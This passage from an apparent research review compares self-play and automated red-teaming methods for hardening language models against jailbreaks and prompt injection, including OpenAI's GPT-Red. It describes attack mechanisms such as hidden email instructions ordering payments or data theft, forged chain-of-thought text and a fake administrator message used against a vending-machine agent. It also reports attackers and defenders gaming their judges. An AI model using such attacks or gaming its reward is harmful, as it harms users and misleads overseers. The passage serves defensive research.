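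Most of these benchmarks are nominally on the fourth of the five levels, because a different method produced the attacks. But Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC train on plain requests from WildJailbreak and test on disguised requests from the same collection. WildJailbreak's disguised requests are plain ones rewritten with tactics taken from real users, and the attackers in training also rewrite plain requests. TriPlay-RL's attacker starts from HarmBench requests, and Safety Self-Play's training goals include some. HarmBench's jailbreaks are less like what the first three methods train on, but they are fixed texts, many written for other models.

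Attacks that adapt to the trained defender are a harder test on the same level. Three teams ran PAIR, which repeatedly revises its prompt, against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% (a 39% reduction) in Liu and colleagues' test, from 44.4% to 31.9% (28%) in Wen and colleagues', and from 45.0% to 37.2% (17%) in Paulus and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, measured the largest reduction, and the other two teams, who developed rival methods, measured smaller ones, though the teams' settings also differed.

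Attacks spread over a conversation were much harder to stop. Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn method, but the attacker's initial training did not include conversations. To produce conversations, they changed the attacker's instructions so that it could react to earlier replies. They then tested the defender with X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, using ten plans for each of 158 harmful requests. The share of plans that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%, and the share of requests for which at least one plan worked fell from 94.9% to 85.4%.

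### Does the attacker need to learn?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions in the table also trained on ordinary conversation. Each cell gives the attack success rate with fixed prompts, then with self-play.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 32.8% → 33.0% |
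| Qwen 7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 21.4% → 22.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 8.4% → 6.4% | 10.4% → 10.6% |
| Llama 8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 13.7% → 14.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% |

Self-play helped consistently on WildJailbreak, the benchmark closest to its training, but had little effect on HarmBench and none on DAN. The fixed prompts also seem to have been plain, unrewritten requests. The gain on WildJailbreak may therefore come from practice with disguised requests, whether or not the attacker was improving.

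A better comparison keeps the attacker but stops it from learning. When Paulus and colleagues did this with Qwen, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, but barely changed on HarmBench. A less prominent design choice mattered more. AdvGame generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent weights, and using the latest weights instead raised attack success on WildJailbreak to 49.5%. The averaging resembles fictitious play, although averaging weights is not the same as mixing past strategies.

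Wen and colleagues got a different result from a similar test. When trained against a frozen attacker, MAGIC's defender was slightly safer than in the full game, with attacks succeeding 12.7% of the time on WildJailbreak instead of 19.8%. But it answered only 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, another test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5% in the full game. In this test, training against a learning attacker mainly reduced over-refusal.

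More training against the same opponent may not help. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) keeps the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, and warns that further training risks overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

### Attackers against unfamiliar defenders

Training curves show only how a defender does against its current attacker. In cross-play, researchers instead send one method's attacker against another method's defender.

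Wen and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen model and MAGIC's trained attacker on five defenders. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

| Defender | Untrained attacker | MAGIC's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| MAGIC's defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

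The trained attacker was stronger against every defender except the one it had trained with, so someone who saw only its results against that defender might have concluded that it had learned nothing.

The last row also gives little information about how robust the defender is. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, much as in a CIAO plot, and concluded that the game had reached an equilibrium. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for and stores attack strategies, succeeded on 54.7% of requests against the finished 7-billion-parameter defender. It had many more attempts than MAGIC's attacker, but a defender at a true equilibrium should have withstood those too, so the pair had more likely reached a mediocre stable state.

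Paulus and colleagues gave AdvGame's attacker ten tries at each HarmBench request. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 11.3% against AdvGame's defender. The last figure is more limited evidence, because AdvGame's defender had trained with this attacker. A fair comparison would also test AdvGame's defender against Self-RedTeam's attacker.

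PAIR, an attack method from neither project, succeeded 37.2% of the time against Self-RedTeam's defender and 7.2% against AdvGame's, so AdvGame's advantage is probably real for attacks written in ordinary language. The advantage disappeared against GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find strings that need not be readable. GCG succeeded 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left unreadable attacks out of their aims.

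These comparisons do not include the third level of test, which trains a new attacker against the finished defender. Tseng and colleagues used this test to show that the hardened KataGo was still vulnerable.

### Fooling the judge and pleasing it

An attacker can earn rewards by changing the request instead of disguising it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it rewrote many unrelated seed requests to be about disinformation campaigns. The share of rewrites that kept their seed's label, harmful or harmless, fell to about 60%. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for preserving this label, but a rewrite can keep the label and still change the topic. AdvGame separately checks that the rewritten request keeps the original meaning.

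MAGIC's reward includes no such check, and it uses the seed to determine whether the defender should have refused. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender earns 0.5 for a helpful answer and 1.5 for a refusal, so the game trains it to refuse a harmless question. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but its reward doesn't enforce this.

A defender can also learn to get higher rewards from the judge without becoming safer. When Paulus and colleagues replaced AdvGame's comparisons with separate scores for each response, rewards rose during training, but so did attack success, from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards. Both results suggest that the models were exploiting weaknesses in the judge, although rewards from different judges aren't strictly comparable.

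Wen and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they scored responses to the same 320 plain HarmBench requests in two ways. The guard was Qwen3Guard for the Qwen models and WildGuard for Llama. Each cell gives the share of harmful responses before and after training with MAGIC.

| Model | According to the guard | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 25.0% → 1.9% | 25.6% → 13.4% |
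| Qwen 14B | 9.4% → 0.6% | 17.8% → 6.3% |
| Llama 8B | 9.4% → 0.0% | 26.7% → 16.9% |

Training removed more than 90% of the harmful responses as judged by the guard models, but between 37% and 65% as judged by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scale, but they counted only its highest score as a successful attack, which should have made its judgments more lenient.

MAGIC's defenders trained with Qwen3Guard, so they may have learned to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard doesn't flag. This can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender trained with WildGuard and had a similar gap, 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. Different guard models may miss the same kinds of harmful answers. The guards also processed only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so they would have missed anything harmful that came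 later.

TriPlay-RL tries to improve the evaluator during the game. Several other models vote on whether each response is unsafe, a refusal or useful guidance, and the evaluator trains on the results. On a test set of 3,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 48% to 56% with 4 billion parameters and from 55% to 64% with 8 billion. More than a third of the smaller evaluators' labels were still wrong, yet attack success against their defenders fell. The 14-billion-parameter evaluator started at 97% and reached 98%, so training it can't have contributed much to the strongest results. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify an evaluator's errors. Voting doesn't remove errors that the voters share, so the evaluator learns them as correct labels.

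## Does the number or the variety of training attacks matter?

Many contests between language models depend on a judge, but for some prompt injections an ordinary program can check whether the attack worked. If an attacker wants an assistant to transfer money, the program only has to check the simulated bank account. A developer still has to decide which attacks to train on. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues tested whether developers should prefer the attacker that breaks the most tasks.

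### A larger collection and a weaker defence

The experiment used two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model acting as an assistant with tools, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts.

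The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not part of the training. ChatInject is a set of fixed texts that imitate the formatting of a conversation, while TAP and a genetic search keep revising their text after failures. The most successful attack against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection worked on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the most successful attack against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

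He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-8B and with imitation training, in which the model learns to act as it did before the injection was added. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the best attack broke.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
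| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but only one gap, between 11 and 19, is larger than two tasks. Even that gap is uncertain, because two equally vulnerable models tested on separate sets of 40 tasks would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so comparing them is little help in judging whether the number of attacks matters.

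He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks from those on which fixed attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running the adaptive attacks on every task would have taken too much computing. The percentages would therefore probably be lower on AgentDojo as a whole.

Differences in ability may explain part of the largest gap. On 97 tasks without any injection, the Qwen copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53 and the copy trained on PISmith's completed 59. A model that completes fewer ordinary tasks may also carry out fewer injected ones. The training method made a bigger difference than the attacker. With PISmith's collection, imitation cut the number of broken tasks from 19 to 5, though the model completed only 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

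The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that the larger collection did harm.

### One strategy in many wordings

Attacks can vary in topic, wording or mechanism. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction that claims the user's task is already finished and then orders a payment. The attacker could change the topic by telling the assistant to delete a file instead, or the wording by paraphrasing the claim. It could change the mechanism by dropping the claim and disguising the order as an item on the assistant's to-do list. He et al. suspect that many of PISmith's extra successes came from applying a few mechanisms to more tasks.

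Reinforcement learning encourages attackers to repeat themselves, because repeating a successful attack earns as much reward as finding a new one. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, introduced RL-Hammer and found that it often settled on a universal strategy. One trained attacker simply put stock sentences before and after the malicious request, so anyone could have reproduced the attack by copying those sentences, without using the model.

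They also tried four diversity rewards, based on overlap in wording or similarity in meaning. Measured diversity rose, but often because the attacker switched letters between upper and lower case or added irrelevant text at the start. These edits can move a text's embedding without changing why the attack works.

*PISmith* takes another approach, which is to reward randomness in the attacker's choice of words when it falls too low. The strength of this bonus depends on the current success rate $\bar r$:

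$$\beta(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\text{max}} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

If the threshold $\tau$ were 0.4, an attacker that succeeded 10% of the time would receive three-quarters of the extra bonus, and one that succeeded 40% of the time would receive none. PISmith also gives rare successes up to about five times their usual weight. Both features help it find a first way through a strong defence, which is its purpose. But the pressure to explore weakens once an attack works, and random word choice can produce many paraphrases of one mechanism.

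Embedding measures can also be misleading because they are affected by prompt length. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the spread of three attackers' prompt embeddings fell by 37% to 39% within 12 rounds, while attack success stayed above its starting level. The drop was smaller when the comparison used prompts of similar length, so length accounted for part of it.

However, success and variety don't always conflict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones were also more varied. That comparison also used embeddings, so it can't show whether the better attackers used more mechanisms.

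Liu and colleagues measured mechanisms more directly by having GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of tactics of 4. If it uses one tactic 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. An attacker trained alone came to rely mostly on one tactic, while the self-play attacker kept a balanced mix.

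### A reward for unexplained successes

PIPETTE's remedy is an attacker that earns an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that its past successes don't explain. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the assistant, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program turns these descriptions into embeddings, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and looks for a small set of building blocks $D$ that can reconstruct them:

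$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12 \lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \sum_{k,j} |\Gamma_{kj}|$$

The dictionary $D$ has 32 columns, each representing a strategy. $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description, and the second term makes most of the entries of $\Gamma$ zero. An attack that combines two familiar strategies should therefore need only two nonzero entries. Another language model writes a readable name and definition for each strategy.

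When a new attack arrives, the program finds the few strategies that best reconstruct its description. A grader, also a language model, then rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The program rescales this rating to a score $E$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. A successful attack rated 2 earns 0.75, one rated 5 earns nothing extra, and gibberish earns nothing because it fails. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It keeps the old records, as a hall of fame would, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an old strategy.

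Changing letter case should no longer help the attacker, because the grader compares mechanisms. But the attacker might still learn to write attacks that the describing model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, misunderstands. He and colleagues did not check the grader against human judgments.

He and colleagues used the same score to measure how well each attacker's past successes explained ChatInject, which none of the attackers had trained on. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 with RL-Hammer's attacks and reached about 0.60 with those from PIPETTE's attacker. With PISmith's attacks, it stagnated or fell after the first two rebuilds. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove a mechanism it already contains, so the fall reflects a flaw in the measure. They suggest that frequent strategies may displace rare ones from the dictionary.

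PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the 560 tasks and supplied 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B. Models trained on its collections had the best results in all four setups. The strongest test attack broke 8 of the 40 tasks for Qwen and 4 for Llama after reinforcement learning, and 1 for Qwen and 2 for Llama after imitation. This advantage is more consistent than the difference between the other two attackers. But PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models and covered the most tasks. Its attacker also practised on 12 tasks per step, compared with 4 for the other two, so variety of strategy wasn't the only difference.

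### Training the assistant to finish its task

The second half of PIPETTE tries to stop injections without making the model abandon its work. Before each action, the model has to check whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned action serves the user's request. A judge rewards the model for making these checks.

One reward for a whole task can't tell the model which of its words caused a failure. PIPETTE therefore scores each word $y_j$ by imagining two notes added to the context $H$. Note $z^+$ points out the injection and says to ignore it, and note $z^-$ says to obey it:

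$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}$$

If a word has a probability of 0.6 with the first note and 0.2 with the second, its score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and training makes the word more likely. The notes are used only in training, when the developer knows where the injection is.

On PIPETTE's collection, reinforcement learning with only the whole-task reward cut ChatInject's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%. The explicit checks lowered it to 2.4% and the word-level scores to 1.4%. The checks and scores had a larger benefit for the share of tasks completed, which rose from 45.5% to 58.1% under attack and from 59.8% to 65.0% without an attack, slightly above the original model's 61.9%.

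The next table compares the full method with other trained defences on the same 40 tasks. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers the 97 ordinary tasks.

| Model | Defence | TAP succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
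| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

Fixed attacks showed little difference between the defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, five fixed attacks averaged a 0.5% success rate against each of SecOPD and PIPETTE, while the genetic search broke six times as many tasks with SecOPD as with PIPETTE. On this model, PIPETTE also reduced the share of user tasks completed during the TAP attack from 97.5% to 87.5%.

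Both searches are tests at the fourth of the five levels. He and colleagues skipped the third level, which would mean training PIPETTE's own attacker again, this time against the finished defender. The model that wrote the test attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

### Evidence from other defenders

The same team had tested a similar reward a few months earlier in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They added RL-Hammer's attacks to a model's training data, and the new examples clustered around two templates. Even this narrow collection helped overall, reducing the average attack success rate across five unseen families from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for one unseen family, which others have cited as evidence that narrow training backfires.

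They then ran the attacker with and without a strategy reward, training a new defender on the attacks from each stretch of 50 steps. With the reward, ChatInject's success against these defenders fell from 50% after the first stretch to 20% after the fifth. Without it, success rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support the idea that new strategies make better training data. But the final gap is small, and the rewarded run only reached the level where the other run started.

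*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) focused on strong attacks and did not explicitly reward variety. It used PAIR to refine each training injection, choosing from up to 240 candidates. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, which trains on simple fixed templates, this reduced the success of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. When a new training objective was added, attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Strong attacks are therefore useful even without a reward for variety. Searching separately for each example may also have found more attack mechanisms than training one attacker across all tasks would have, but the results don't isolate that effect.

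Jailbreak researchers have developed other ways to keep an attacker from repeating itself. Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced curiosity-driven attackers, which earn a bonus for prompts unlike their earlier ones. Lee and colleagues (2024) used generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If two attacks have rewards of 3 and 1, a GFlowNet should produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, while ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce only the first. Models that Lee and colleagues trained on the resulting attacks resisted attackers trained with other reinforcement-learning methods. This suggests that variety helps, although both projects measured variety by wording or embeddings.

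*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded an attacker for changing its style over successive attempts, but its injections were only about as varied as those of a model prompted to write them without special training. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) instead defines variety by risk category and attack style, as Rainbow Teaming does, and argues against relying on a single attacker. However, the risk category is a topic, so an attacker could fill ten cells in a grid of categories and styles by using one style on ten topics.

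The number of training attacks matters more in rapid response, which assumes that some jailbreaks will get through and that developers can react after seeing a few. Peng and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate many variations of each observed jailbreak, then trained a filter on them. After seeing one example of each strategy, their best method cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and that of jailbreaks from a different distribution by a factor of more than 15. Both the number of variations and the quality of the model that wrote them mattered. Training on variations can therefore teach a defender to recognise a strategy once someone has found it.

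### Counting techniques

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a fixed taxonomy of 34 techniques for constructing an injection, divided into 132 narrower ones, instead of relying on an attacker's own idea of novelty. Its program, AutoPI, prompts a language model to write an attack for each narrow technique and to revise the attacks that fail. The table shows its results against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, alongside those of Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

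| Attacker | Tasks broken with equal computing | Techniques with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search of the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

More than 99% of the successful attacks in *Climbing the Hill* included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis also report that OpenAI's GPT-Red narrowed to a few strategies when it trained against one defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training against several models and judging the variety of attacks by inspection.

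AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it searches the same taxonomy that defines the score. To reduce the bias, Damianakis and Psounis had one model, Claude Opus 5.5, label each attack three times from its text alone. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. But a technique counts as covered after a single success, so a collection could cover many techniques and still contain very few examples of most of them.

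The results show that breaking more tasks is different from finding more techniques. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on the attacks, so their results don't show which of the two produces a better defender.

### Which kind of variety predicts robustness?

The evidence is weakest for variety of topic. PISmith broke about twice as many of Qwen's training tasks as RL-Hammer did, but its collection of attacks did not produce a clearly stronger defender. Variety of wording seems to help against a known strategy, as rapid response shows, but there is less reason to expect it to protect against a strategy missing from the collection.

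Variety of attack mechanisms is the best-supported predictor of robustness to unseen attacks. In a jailbreak experiment cited by Damianakis and Psounis, Dabas and colleagues held the number of training examples fixed and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the examples covered more skills. PIPETTE's results suggest the same for prompt injection, as does the trend in the team's earlier experiment, though PIPETTE's design does not separate variety from number.

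A fairly simple experiment is missing for prompt injection. A developer could draw 4,000 attacks from each of the RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE collections, matched by task and how often they succeed against the original model. The developer could then train several models on each sample and test them all against the same adaptive attacks on randomly chosen tasks. If PIPETTE's sample still produced the strongest defenders, its advantage would be hard to explain by the number of attacks, their strength or the range of tasks.

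## Self-play at production scale

Most of the language models in these experiments had fewer than 40 billion parameters and were trained for research. OpenAI has applied the same idea to models it sells. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browser agent. In July 2026 the company presented GPT-Red, a much larger attacker trained by self-play and then used to train GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-Red*, training the attacker took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has documented. Self-RedTeam, by comparison, trained on four GPUs in a few hours.

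### An attacker that can test its drafts

OpenAI built the contests from tasks that it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. One round works like this:

1. The program chooses a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
2. The defender works until it reaches something that an outsider could have written, such as a web page. The program pauses it there and lets the attacker edit that item.
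3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It can also write code that tries many versions at once.
4. The attacker submits one final attack. Automatic checks look for broken rules, and an attack that fails them earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

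The attacker may edit a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not files that the defender has good reason to trust. This roughly matches what a criminal who controls one web page could do. But the attacker sometimes sees the defender's entire run and the probabilities of its words, which a criminal attacking a commercial service usually could not see.

The separate rewards discourage blanket refusal, because a defender that refuses leaves the user's task unfinished.

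Testing drafts against the defender helps an attacker even without training. OpenAI gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker broke more tasks when it could revise after each query than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

On many tasks an ordinary program decides who won, but the attacker can still exploit the program. In one task, the defender's instructions banned emojis and other special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI found that its attackers often used such ambiguities.

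### Many defenders instead of one

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker needed only one working attack and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If several defenders resist different attacks, no single attack beats them all, so the attacker has to find each defender's weakness.

OpenAI checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer. The attacker had therefore learned to adjust to its target, although learning one narrow strategy for each defender would produce much the same result.

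The company also trained attackers while keeping the defenders fixed. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained with but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat one strategy. The paper gives no figures for these results.

When both sides learned, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender. This is historical progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, with little sign of cycling. In a controlled experiment on direct injections, where the attacker writes a message that tries to override higher-ranking instructions, OpenAI trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test its drafts, and one that learned. Defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside their training. This is useful evidence because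 the smaller studies had mixed results on whether the attacker needs to learn, but it covers only one kind of attack.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by rerunning scenarios from a public 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

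Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI also says that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, which a comparison on fixed scenarios can't measure.

A second test suggests that the training mattered most on harder tasks. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new tasks. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

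OpenAI also set GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Its message included false information that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

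The vending machine case shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a deployed agent. This is only one case, and few criminals would have such a close copy of their target to practise on.

### Forged reasoning

Reasoning models write private notes, called a chain of thought, before they act. An early version of GPT-Red, the attacker, learned to imitate the style of these notes in text that the defender would read. The defender then treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and acted on its conclusions. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compared this to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

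OpenAI calls this a fake chain of thought. Its researchers had chosen the tasks and goals but had not seen this strategy before. It appeared later in training, after the attacker had tried cruder methods such as telling the defender to ignore its instructions. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

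Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found the same weakness without GPT-Red and call it chain-of-thought forgery in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, their work was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first wrote about theirs. OpenAI has since updated its paper to acknowledge the team.

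Ye and colleagues also offer an explanation. Models apparently judge who wrote a text partly by how it sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from someone else. The researchers measured how strongly a model's internal activity marks a piece of text as the model's own reasoning. Forged reasoning scored 79% on average, and the model's real reasoning scored 68%. Across 626 attempted jailbreaks, the success rate rose almost steadily as models more strongly mistook forged reasoning for their own.

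If that is right, training on forged reasoning may fix one symptom of a broader weakness. The vending-machine attack may have exploited the same confusion, using a false administrator instead of forged reasoning.

### Why GPT-5.6's results range from 0% to almost 50%

OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked against a defender. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The table gives the corresponding attack success rates beside those from other tests.

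| Attacks | Level of test | Success rate against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks, and attacks on kinds of task left out of training | 2 | 11% to just under 50% |
| New search by GPT-Red, indirect injections | 3 | Below 4% |
| New search by GPT-Red, direct injections | 3 | 0.05% |
| People's attacks from the 2025 contest | 4 | 0% |

The success rates fall as the levels rise, although higher levels should be harder to pass. One reason is that the saved attacks in the first row include those that OpenAI kept because they were unusually strong, whereas the two rows for new searches average over everything GPT-Red tried, including its failures. Also, the 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, while the figure below 4% against GPT-5.6 is a share of attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

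The attacks in the last row are fixed texts people wrote before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt to it. Direct injections are probably easier to resist than indirect ones because they arrive in a message the model can identify as lower-ranked, while indirect ones sit inside material the model needs for its task. OpenAI says some test cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so no model could score 100%. The only human attack that seemed to succeed had been graded incorrectly.

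A harder test on the third level than the new searches would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6. In the searches, GPT-Red could revise each attack against GPT-5.6, but it had finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train that model. When Tseng and colleagues trained their attacker further against their hardened KataGo, it found new ways to win. The published results do not include that experiment for GPT-5.6. In this respect, GPT-5.6's own training resembles attack then patch, with each product generation as one round.

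It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI mostly compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways, rather than with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

### The weaknesses GPT-Red practised less

GPT-Red had less practice with attacks spread over a conversation, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks that seek prohibited content, all of which the researchers list as gaps. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is still not very good at the first two, although human attackers would have little trouble spreading an attack over a conversation.

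These gaps provide a rough substitute for the missing comparison. OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), includes a test in which attackers seek harmful help over several messages and adjust to the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5. On a fixed set of injections delivered through search results and other tools, resistance rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for Sol. The model therefore improved on the type of attack that GPT-Red had practised most, but not on a type it had practised little. General progress between models would not obviously produce that pattern, so training on GPT-Red's attacks probably explains much of the improvement.

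Although Sol was the most capable of the three models, it was slightly more vulnerable to indirect injections than the other two. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the system card put the success rate of these attacks at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

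OpenAI says that it also tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, but its announcement gives no figures.

### How Google and Anthropic defend their models

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google had reached a similar conclusion about ability a year earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

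Google's team ran several automated attack methods continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The main scenario was theft of private data. A user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the private emails say, so the program looks for one text $x$ that works across many invented users:

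$$\max_x \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(x, u_i, d_i)$$

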